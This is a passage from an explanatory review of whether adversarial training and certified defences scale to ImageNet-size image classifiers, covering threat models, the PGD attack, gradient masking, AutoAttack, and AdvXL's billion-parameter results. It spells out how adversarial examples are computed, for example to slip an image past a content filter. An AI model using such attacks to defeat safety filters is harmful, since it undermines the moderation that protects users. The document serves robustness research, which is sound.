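# Do adversarial training and certified defences scale to production-size image classifiers?

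## What does robustness mean for an image classifier, and what counts as production size?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "school bus" or "tabby cat". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which use millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn pixel values into a score for each class. Training sets the parameters so that the labelled class gets the highest score on as many example pictures as possible.

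An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, to make the model misclassify it. A ResNet-50, a standard network design, correctly classifies 76.52% of test photographs from ImageNet, the field's usual large collection of labelled images. If an attacker can shift every colour value by up to 4 of its 255 brightness steps, accuracy drops to 0.00%, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report in the model tables of *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of defences.

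Researchers developed most defences on small networks and small images. Whether these defences also work on the classifiers that companies run depends on how one measures robustness and what counts as large.

### Threat models and perturbation budgets

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and how they may change the input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

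An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. Someone trying to get a pornographic image past a filter, for example, needs the label "safe", and other wrong labels don't help.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, by Dong, Fu and colleagues, distinguishes four kinds of attack by what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. The other three kinds are black-box. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model and hopes that adversarial examples for it also fool the target. In a score-based attack, the attacker can query the target and see the probabilities it returns, while in a decision-based attack the attacker sees only the predicted class.

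Most research assumes the attacker has white-box access, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues add that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse. The white-box assumption is cautious, because a service that keeps its parameters private faces weaker attackers than the benchmark assumes.

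The attacker's capabilities are defined by a limit on the size of the change to the image. An image is represented as a list of *d* numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel, and the attacker's change is a list δ of the same length. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest entry, ignoring sign, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum allowed value of whichever norm is used. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every value by up to ε, whereas under an ℓ2 budget, larger changes to some values leave less room for changes to others.

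RobustBench uses ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, and 4/255 for ImageNet. Such budgets are meant to leave the correct label unchanged, though they don't always. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small human study and estimated that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*).

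Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes within a norm bound, and Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is highly limited. They argue, however, that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. Passing the test is therefore necessary for security but far from sufficient.

### How the standard attack works

Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number measuring how badly the output fits the label. An attacker can run the same machinery the other way, holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the image to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the usual method. The attack starts at a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

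x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y) ) )

L is the loss, θ the parameters and y the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each colour value raises the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so every value moves by the same step, α. The projection Π then returns any value more than ε from the original to that limit. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens the perturbation δ if its length exceeds ε. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single sign step of size ε from the original image.

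Since the loss has many separate peaks, PGD could easily get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. This was nearly right for their own CIFAR-10 network, for which they reported 46% accuracy under attack and the stronger tests now in use give 44.04%. It was badly wrong for many defences developed by others, for reasons discussed below.

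### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Measuring robustness exactly would require the share it classifies correctly under every change the budget allows, but nobody can compute that for a large network. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that for norm budgets the exact calculation is NP-hard even with a single-layer network, so no known method avoids an explosion in running time as the problem grows. Researchers therefore bound the true value from above and below.

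Most papers report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a better attack might also succeed on some of the remaining images. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate of the share of images on which the model is robust.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a verification method guarantees that no change within the budget alters the answer. Some methods give each image its own certified radius, the size of change up to which the guarantee holds. Where the proof fails, the image may be robust all the same, so certified accuracy is a lower bound:

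certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under attack

One network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard has 32.64% robust accuracy and 32.24% certified accuracy at a budget of 8/255, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. But the network has only five layers, and its clean accuracy is 44.73%. The leaderboard's best model reaches 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, but it has no certificate, so its true robust accuracy might be very close to 73.71% or some way below.

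### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

PGD needs a useful gradient to find adversarial examples. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, an effect known as gradient masking. The model then looks robust when tested with PGD.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a simple case. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant leaves every prediction unchanged, because the highest score stays the highest. But the probability of the predicted class then rounds to 1 and the gradient of the usual loss rounds to 0, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model in which nearly every gradient entry had rounded to 0 in this way. Dividing the model's scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work much better.

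Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine uncertified defences from one leading conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. Some defences contained steps with no usable derivative, so the attackers ran the model normally but used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Others added randomness, which the attackers averaged out over many samples. A few ran long chains of computation in which gradients exploded or vanished, and the attackers avoided this by rewriting the problem in different variables. One of the two defences that did not mask gradients was adversarial training with PGD.

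Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of gradient masking. One is a black-box attack beating a white-box attack, which shouldn't happen because the white-box attacker knows strictly more. Researchers proposing new defences began to treat the list as a test for a defence to pass, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some masking shows none of the signs.

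Researchers want defences to be tested instead with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. Even these are easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, although almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation by their own authors. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that the job cannot be automated, but this was before there were capable AI agents. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests such agents on breaking image defences, a task chosen partly because success is trivial to check by measuring accuracy on the altered images.

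### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Tailoring an attack to every defence takes expert time, and the results are hard to compare. Croce and Hein wanted a fixed test that needs no tuning. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the ones before:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when the loss stops rising quickly enough;
- the same attack with a loss built from ratios of score differences, which the rescaling trick cannot flatten;
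- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class;
- Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

On more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for every new defence, and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

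RobustBench applies AutoAttack under fixed budgets and publishes the rankings. To keep the results reliable, it admits only classifiers that have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while predicting. These rules exclude whole families of defence from the standard comparison, including those that rely on random noise.

Even within its limits, AutoAttack sometimes overestimates robust accuracy. One defence, a network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it to 7.4%. RobustBench now flags any model on which the black-box attack does noticeably better than the white-box ones. It also lists the lowest robust accuracy found by any outside attack. Such attacks have lowered one model's figure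 from 71.28% to 64.20% and another's from 75.28% to 73.10%, which moved the second model out of first place.

*VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, and *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) still treats AutoAttack as the de facto gold standard, even though it presents a special attack for one newer type of defence. An AutoAttack score is best read as a good upper estimate of robustness for ordinary networks and a weak one for unusual designs. The score also applies to only one perturbation budget, and Dong and colleagues found that two defences can swap ranks when the budget or the number of attack steps changes.

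### What counts as production size

Parameter count alone is a misleading measure of size. Bartoldson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters. The largest has more parameters than many ImageNet models, yet they still call CIFAR-10 a "toy" dataset. At ImageNet scale, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) puts the largest earlier adversarially trained models at about 200 million parameters and extends the range to 1 billion.

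The second axis is the task itself: image resolution and the number of classes. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels square, while ImageNet models usually take images 224 pixels square and so give an attacker 49 times as many values to alter. More classes mean more ways to be wrong. One network design shows how much this can matter, because RobustBench lists it, trained with 50 million synthetic images each time, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes at the same resolution. With 10 classes it reaches 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. With 100 classes, on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, it has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. Attacks thus overturn about a quarter of its correct answers in the first case and more than two fifths in the second. (CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many real training images per class, so the number of classes may not account for the whole gap.)

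The third axis is training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class version, has about 1.28 million. Models used in real services are often first trained on far larger collections. The last axis is computation per prediction. One pass through the ImageNet networks common in robustness research takes from about 4 billion to well over 16 billion arithmetic operations, and a service has to run at least one pass for every image. A defence that needs a hundred passes per prediction may therefore be impractical for a photo-sharing site, even if it is workable in research experiments.

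| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Usual image size | 32×32 | 224×224 |
| Colour values per image (*d*) | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Training images | 50,000 | about 1.28 million |
| Usual ℓ∞ budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Largest ℓ2 change within that budget | about 1.7 | about 6.1 |

A classifier can reasonably be called production-size if it has at least tens of millions of parameters, handles ImageNet's image resolution, number of classes and amount of data, and uses about as much compute per prediction as an ordinary classifier. Companies seldom publish details of the classifiers they run, so public ImageNet models have to stand in for them.

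ImageNet is an imperfect stand-in for a production system. Every ImageNet test photograph belongs to one of the 1,000 classes, whereas users also upload pictures that belong to none. The benchmark also counts all errors equally. Athalye and colleagues point out that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not matter, yet an untargeted attack that causes this mistake counts as a full success. A moderation service may care about only one or two distinctions, but a single error on those can be serious. A real service can also add account limits, human reviewers or a second model to check the first, none of which the benchmark includes. Croce and colleagues themselves caution that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment.

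### Converting between the two norms

Papers on attacks mostly state budgets in ℓ∞, and many certificates come in ℓ2. The numbers look alike and mean very different things. For any change δ to an image with *d* values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

The ℓ2 length of a change is at most √*d* times its ℓ∞ size, where *d* is the number of values in the image, and it reaches that limit when every value changes by the same amount. A 224×224 image with three colour channels has *d* = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528, so √*d* is about 388. An ℓ∞ change of 4/255 can therefore have an ℓ2 length of up to 388 × 4/255, or about 6.1.

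Conversely, at this resolution an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1 covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to 1/388, or about 0.66/255. A certificate of radius 36/255, a common choice in work on CIFAR-10, would cover them only up to about 0.09/255. The usual ImageNet attack budget is about six times the first ℓ∞ bound and more than forty times the second.

Ordinary image files store each colour value in whole steps of 1/255. Neither certificate covers an attacker who can change every value by one step, but both cover sparser changes. Radius 1 allows one-step changes to about 65,000 of the 150,528 values, or a change from black to full brightness in a single value. Radius 36/255 allows one-step changes to about 1,300 values. Certified accuracy in ℓ2 and robust accuracy in ℓ∞ are not comparable without this conversion.

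### The main defences

Four approaches account for most of the work on robust classifiers. In adversarial training, developers attack the model throughout training and train it on the resulting adversarial examples. Interval bound propagation starts with the range of allowed inputs and computes, layer by layer, a guaranteed range for the value of every unit in the network. Lipschitz-bounded networks have a built-in limit on how much the output can change relative to a change in the input. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer, with a statistical guarantee.

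Other designs change the system around the classifier or the way it computes. Purification is meant to remove the attacker's changes before the image reaches the model. Detection is meant to recognise and reject adversarial examples. Query monitoring checks for the runs of similar requests that black-box attacks tend to produce. A robust shared encoder is one hardened network that supplies image features to many classifiers. Ensembles combine the predictions of several models. Some recent methods spend extra computation on each image at prediction time.

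## Does adversarial training work on large ImageNet models?

Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low loss on the training images as they are, whereas adversarial training looks for parameters that give a low loss on the worst version of each image within the budget. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L( f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ )

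Here f_θ is the network with parameters θ, and xᵢ, yᵢ and δᵢ are a training image, its correct label and the attacker's change to it. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a few steps of PGD. If the approximation is poor, the network learns to resist only weak attacks, as happened in the early work on ImageNet.

One training step with a k-step attack goes as follows:

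1. Take a batch of images and add a small random change to each.
2. Run k steps of PGD on the images, keeping the parameters fixed. Each step takes one forward pass, to get the loss, and one backward pass, to get the gradient with respect to the image.
3. Run the network forward and backward once more on the finished adversarial examples, this time to get the gradient with respect to the parameters, and update the parameters.

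Ordinary training uses one forward and one backward pass per batch, on unaltered images. A k-step attack adds k forward and k backward passes, for a total of k + 1 pairs. The true ratio of computation is lower, because the attack passes can skip the parameter gradients, which make up roughly a third of the work in a normal training step. Training with three attack steps therefore takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training, and training with ten steps takes nearly eight times as much. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) uses a rougher rule, multiplying the ordinary training time by the number of attack steps.

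Adversarial training adds computation only during training. The finished model is an ordinary network that needs one forward pass per image, which is a large advantage over defences that add computation to every prediction.

### Cheaper variants and catastrophic overfitting

Two shortcuts reduce the compute needed for adversarial training. "Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the parameters and the image. It runs each batch several times in a row and updates both the network and the perturbation after each pass. Developers then cut the number of passes through the dataset by the same factor, so the total compute stays close to that of ordinary training. However, the network learns less from repeated passes over one batch than it would from fresh batches.

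Single-step training sets k to 1 and uses the fast gradient sign method, usually from a random starting point. It takes less than twice as much compute as ordinary training, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD falls from a reasonable level to almost zero during training, often within a single pass over the data, while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high or rises.

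Single-step adversarial training can fail because one large step finds the worst change only if the loss rises in a nearly straight line across the whole budget. Training can lower the loss by curving the loss surface around the training images so that the single step lands somewhere harmless. PGD still finds adversarial examples because it recalculates the gradient after every small step. Training has then caused unintentional gradient masking, which monitoring with only the single-step attack won't reveal. The usual precaution is to run PGD periodically on some held-out images and stop training if accuracy collapses.

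The shortcuts reduce robustness even when training does not collapse. In the RobustBench model list of Croce and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained with single-step attacks has 55.62% clean and 26.24% robust accuracy at 4/255. *EasyRobust* (2025), which presents a toolkit for training robust vision models, compares its own ResNet-50 with both shortcuts. Under AutoAttack, its model is 6.32 percentage points more accurate than the free version and 8.66 points more accurate than the single-step version, which puts the three at roughly 35%, 29% and 26%. Its clean accuracy is also higher, by 5.14 and 9.48 points. The training recipes may differ in more than the number of attack steps, so these gaps are only a rough estimate of the shortcuts' effect.

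### Early attempts on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio were the first to apply adversarial training to ImageNet, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). They trained Inception v3, a Google image classifier, on 50 machines, with half of each batch clean and half attacked. The attack took one gradient step towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. They chose the size of the step at random for each image, up to 16/255, because a network trained at one fixed size became robust only to that size.

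Against the kind of attack used in training, at 16/255, the adversarially trained network classified 73.9% of attacked images correctly, compared with 29.5% for an ordinarily trained one. Its accuracy on clean images was less than one percentage point lower. But when Kurakin and colleagues repeated the attack in small steps, its accuracy at 4/255 fell to 7.5%, barely above the ordinary network's 5.5%. Training on multi-step attacks didn't help, and they guessed that much larger models might be necessary.

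Kurakin and colleagues also found a problem they called label leaking. When they trained and tested with the fast gradient sign method, the network was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. That attack uses the correct label to compute its single step, so the perturbation carries a simple, predictable trace of the label, which the network had learned to use. The effect vanished with multi-step attacks, whose output is more varied. They advised against testing with single-step attacks that use the true label.

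Two years later, Kannan and colleagues got multi-step adversarial training to converge on ImageNet. Training took about six days on 53 workers with one graphics card each, 50 to compute gradients and three as backups. Plain PGD training, on a mixture of clean and attacked images, gave only 3.9% accuracy under a white-box attack with a budget of 16/255. Their own method, adversarial logit pairing, raised this to 27.9%. It adds a penalty for any difference between the logits (raw class scores before conversion to probabilities) of a clean image and those of its attacked copy.

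Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye overturned this result later the same year in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Using the published model and evaluation code, they found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attacker obtained the intended wrong label 98.6% of the time. Under an untargeted attack, accuracy was 0.1%.

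Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit pairing sometimes made it bumpier. Attacks needed more steps but still succeeded. They also pointed out that the method departs from the min-max objective by including the loss on clean images and by training with targeted attacks, which don't simply maximise the loss. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released models but said that their own figures came from different, unreleased ones.

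This episode is not evidence that PGD training cannot work at ImageNet scale. The budget was 16/255, four times the one in use today, and even the plain PGD result of 3.9% came from an attack of at most ten steps. By October 2019 a research group had released a ResNet-50 that keeps 29.22% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

### Better architectures and recipes

That figure doubled over the next four years, as the RobustBench list of Croce and colleagues shows. The last column is the share of a model's correct answers that remain correct under the attack.

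| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Correct answers surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ResNet-50 | 62.56% | 29.22% | 47% |
| 2020 | ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% | 55% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46% | 38.14% | 56% |
| 2022 | XCiT-L12 | 73.76% | 47.60% | 65% |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | 77.00% | 57.70% | 75% |
| 2023 | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% | 75% |

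Only part of the gain came from size, though the networks at the bottom have almost 200 million parameters, compared with about 26 million for a ResNet-50. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) added improvements to small networks one after another and measured the effect of each. Their main example, ConvNeXt-T, is a modernised convolutional network with 28.6 million parameters that started at 37.1% robust accuracy.

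The first change was to the stem, the layers that take in the raw image. The standard stem cuts the image into separate square patches and encodes each in one step. The new convolutional stem instead shrinks the image gradually with small overlapping filters. This raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy by only half a point, to 37.6%. Starting from an ordinary pre-trained model instead of random parameters raised it to 42.2%. Heavy data augmentation, meaning strong random distortions and blends of the training images, raised it to 47.5%, and training for 300 passes over the data instead of 50 raised it to 49.5%. Over the course of these changes, clean accuracy rose from 64.0% to 72.7%. The same changes raised the robust accuracy of a small vision transformer, a network that splits the image into patches and lets them exchange information, from 31.8% to 48.1%.

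Earlier researchers had reported that heavy augmentation made adversarial training collapse. Singh and colleagues also saw training fail when they used heavy augmentation on a ConvNeXt with random initial parameters, but it worked when they started from a network that already classified clean images well. Besides its half-point gain, the stem alone raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy against ℓ2 attacks, which the training did not include, from 28.9% to 40.2%.

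So a network of roughly ResNet-50's size scored about 14 points higher than the best ResNet-50 in the table. None of this required more labelled images. Starting from models pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many images, gave no further benefit.

In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and trained the Swin-L in the last row of the table. Swin is a vision transformer that exchanges information within small windows of the image. Their models and code are part of the ARES toolkit. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) describe the training recipe as three-step PGD for 300 passes over the data with strong augmentation. This is similar to the recipe Singh and colleagues used, and Liu's and Singh's groups reached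 nearly the same robust accuracy at every model size they have in common.

Small differences in accuracy between such models mean little, because accuracy varies with the choice of test images. Swin-L has 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on the toolkit's random sample of 1,000 test images, nearly three points more than on the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses. With 1,000 images, the standard error from sampling alone is about 1.5 points.

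### AdvXL: a billion parameters and a billion images

Apart from any pre-training, all the models so far learned only from ImageNet-1K. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether adversarial training benefits from scale as ordinary training does. They estimated that training at full resolution with strong attacks on billions of images would take about 250 times the compute of the previous record holder. Their framework, AdvXL, reduces this to about 12 times by splitting training into a long, lightweight stage and a short, compute-intensive one.

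By default, AdvXL first pre-trains on images 112 pixels square, using a weak attack with a single step. This reduces computation because a vision transformer's computation grows with the number of patches, and halving an image's width and height leaves a quarter of them. AdvXL then fine-tunes on images 224 pixels square with three attack steps, for a schedule that is usually roughly 10 to 100 times shorter.

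Wang and colleagues tested each of these choices on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with about 87 million parameters, using a 20-step PGD attack. With full-size images throughout, the model reached 75.5% clean and 54.5% robust accuracy. Pre-training at 112 pixels took a quarter of the compute and lowered each figure by only about two points. Keeping images at full size but discarding three quarters of their patches took the same compute and was clearly worse, with 46.5% robust accuracy when they dropped patches at random and 49.3% when they kept one connected block. Shrinking the image probably works better because the whole object remains visible.

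Using a weaker attack during pre-training did not visibly reduce robustness. Pre-training with one, two and three attack steps gave 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% robust accuracy after fine-tuning, and the single-step version had the best clean accuracy. More steps did help during fine-tuning, raising robust accuracy from 50.6% with one step to 52.5% with three. The model trained with single-step attacks in both stages still had 50.6% robust accuracy under PGD, so catastrophic overfitting evidently did not occur in that run, though nothing in the method prevents it.

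Fine-tuning was essential. It raised the robust accuracy of the model pre-trained on small images from 39.3% to 52.5%. When Wang and colleagues spent the same extra compute on longer pre-training instead, the results were much worse.

### Captions in place of class labels

Web images come with captions rather than one of 1,000 class names, so the usual classification loss doesn't apply to them. AdvXL takes its targets from CLIP, a method that trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. Wang and colleagues froze a text network already trained this way and trained only the image network, on attacked images, to match the caption vectors.

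For a batch of n image–caption pairs, let s_ij be the similarity between the vector of image i and the vector of caption j. The loss is

L = −(1/2n) Σᵢ [ log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s_ij/τ) ) + log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s_ji/τ) ) ]

where τ is a scaling factor that the model learns. The loss is low when each image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and each caption is closer to its own image than to the others. The attacker changes the images to raise this loss, and the parameter update lowers it again, so the min-max structure stays the same. The frozen text network could be small. Three sizes gave robust accuracies of 62.2%, 62.2% and 62.3%.

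(Some researchers start from a finished CLIP image encoder and harden it afterwards, which is a different and much cheaper approach.)

### What scale contributed

Wang and colleagues varied model size, the amount of data and training length. The table gives compute relative to their ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet-1K alone. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are vision transformers of increasing size. Robust accuracy is again accuracy under 20-step PGD at 4/255.

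| Model | Data added to ImageNet-1K | Images seen in pre-training | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 0.3 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 1 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 million | 3.4 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 2 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
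| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 4.8 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 5.2 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 23 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet-1K alone, going from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the compute and added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. Switching to a larger, more varied dataset added 1.4 points to ViT-L at no extra compute, and training longer on that dataset added another 2.2. ViT-H's lead over ViT-L grew to 2.2 points only with the larger dataset. These results give some support to Kurakin and colleagues' old guess that robustness needs bigger models, though bigger models also need more data.

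The two rows with web data are harder to interpret. LAION-400M and DataComp-1B contain about 400 million and 1.3 billion captioned web images. The last row differs from the one above it in model, dataset, schedule and image size, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the six-point gain.

The ranking of architectures changed as scale grew. ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 1.7 points on ImageNet-1K, but with LAION-400M the larger ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 3.7 points. Swin, the previous record holder's architecture, could not be included because on 112×112-pixel images its last layers have only a 3×3 grid of positions, smaller than the 7×7 window they use.

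### The record

The largest AdvXL model is ViT-g/14, with 1.013 billion parameters. It was pre-trained on 5.12 billion image samples, or about four passes through DataComp-1B. Its recipe differs from the default. Pre-training used a two-step attack and images only 84 pixels square, which gives 36 patches per image instead of the usual 256. After the normal fine-tuning, the model had a short final stage of training at 336 pixels.

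ViT-g/14 reaches 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The best earlier model, the ARES Swin-L, had 78.9% and 59.6%. About 85% of ViT-g/14's correct answers stay correct under attack, compared with 75% for Swin-L. ViT-H/14, trained in the same way, has the same clean accuracy as ViT-g/14 and 69.8% robust accuracy. It took about 7.5 times the compute of Swin-L, while ViT-g/14 took 12 times, so the last 1.2 points of robust accuracy required about 60% more compute.

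A small part of the jump may come from the 336-pixel stage rather than from scale. Singh and colleagues found that larger images made attacks less successful, even though they give the attacker more values to change. Their ConvNeXt-L's robust accuracy rose from 57.7% to 59.4% when they tested it at 320 pixels instead of 224. ViT-H/14 scored 68.2% under PGD before the last stage and 69.8% after it under AutoAttack, which is normally the harder test. These results suggest that the 336-pixel stage contributed perhaps two or three of the eleven points.

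The training used only ℓ∞ attacks, but it also partly protected the model against attacks in other norms. With an ℓ2 budget of 2, ViT-g/14 has 70.4% robust accuracy, 14.2 points above the best earlier model trained for ℓ∞. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. With an ℓ1 budget of 75, the model has 46.7% robust accuracy, an improvement of 12.9 points. These budgets allow changes that the training never included, such as turning four colour values from black to full brightness under the ℓ2 budget, or 75 under the ℓ1 budget. The ℓ1 attacks still make the model misclassify about 44% of the images it otherwise gets right, so ℓ∞ training on a billion images does not make a model robust to small changes in general.

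The model is an ordinary transformer with no random or non-differentiable parts, the kind of network on which AutoAttack is most reliable. Wang and colleagues have also published the weights of both large models and scripts to repeat the evaluation, so anyone can try a stronger attack.

### Has anything overtaken it?

No result from 2025 or 2026 appears to have passed 71.0%. RobustBench's public ranking of downloadable ImageNet models is misleading here because it omits AdvXL. As of May 2026, its top entry was another Swin-L, trained with MIMIR, at 59.68%, followed by the ARES Swin-L at 59.56%. The two differ by six images out of 5,000 in the test set.

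Researchers still use the older models as the standard robust classifiers. In a November 2026 study, Reznik and colleagues used four ARES models, including Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L. They used an image generator to create pictures on which two robust models confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two models' answers. Each model agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to set it against another model, about the rate expected from guessing. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's answer at least 85% of the time. Adversarial training had made these models' predictions stable under small changes to photographs, but it had not given them the category boundaries that people use.

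The newest training result on ImageNet is for a smaller network. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use diffusion models, which are image generators that learn by removing noise from pictures. They generated 4 million extra training images with one and added a loss term that pulls the classifier's internal features for an attacked image towards those that a frozen diffusion model computes for the same image. The diffusion model isn't used after training, so predictions take the same amount of computation as before.

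With this method and a strong pre-trained model as the starting point, ConvNeXt-B reached 76.30% clean and 56.42% robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues had already reached 55.82% robust accuracy with the same architecture in 2023, and Singh and colleagues 56.14% with a convolutional stem. Three years of work on the training recipe have therefore raised the robust accuracy of a network of about 90 million parameters by about half a point. The available techniques seem close to their limit on ImageNet at that size, while the one large jump came from using far more images and a larger model. Nobody seems to have published a bigger adversarial training run since.

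### The remaining cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training still lowers a classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs (its clean accuracy), though by less than it used to. In the RobustBench list, the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy 12.5 points below that of the standard one. AdvXL's ViT-g/14 has a clean accuracy of 83.9%, higher than the standard ResNet-50's, but it is about forty times larger, so the comparison isn't really fair.

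AdvXL's ViT-g/14 is less accurate on unaltered images than other large models. Google's CoCa, with about 2 billion parameters, reached 91.0% on ImageNet in 2022. In the same year EVA, a vision transformer about the same size as AdvXL's, reached nearly 90% without adversarial training. The ViT-g/14 scores about six points lower than EVA, which means it makes roughly 60% more mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether more data would close this gap or whether some loss is unavoidable. For a service that rarely faces attacks, six points is a lot to give up. But under a white-box attack, the ViT-g/14 still classifies 71% of the images correctly, while an ordinary classifier keeps almost none of its accuracy.

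## How much more robustness can scale buy?

AdvXL raised the ImageNet record by eleven points, mostly through a larger network and far more images. Few groups can afford to test whether scaling up again would do the same. On CIFAR-10, where training is much cheaper, researchers have trained hundreds of networks and fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from network size and the amount of data.

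### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained eight networks of different sizes on 5 million to 100 million generated images each. They also varied image quality, measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images. Perfect synthetic images would have an FID of 0, and their generators' scores ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.

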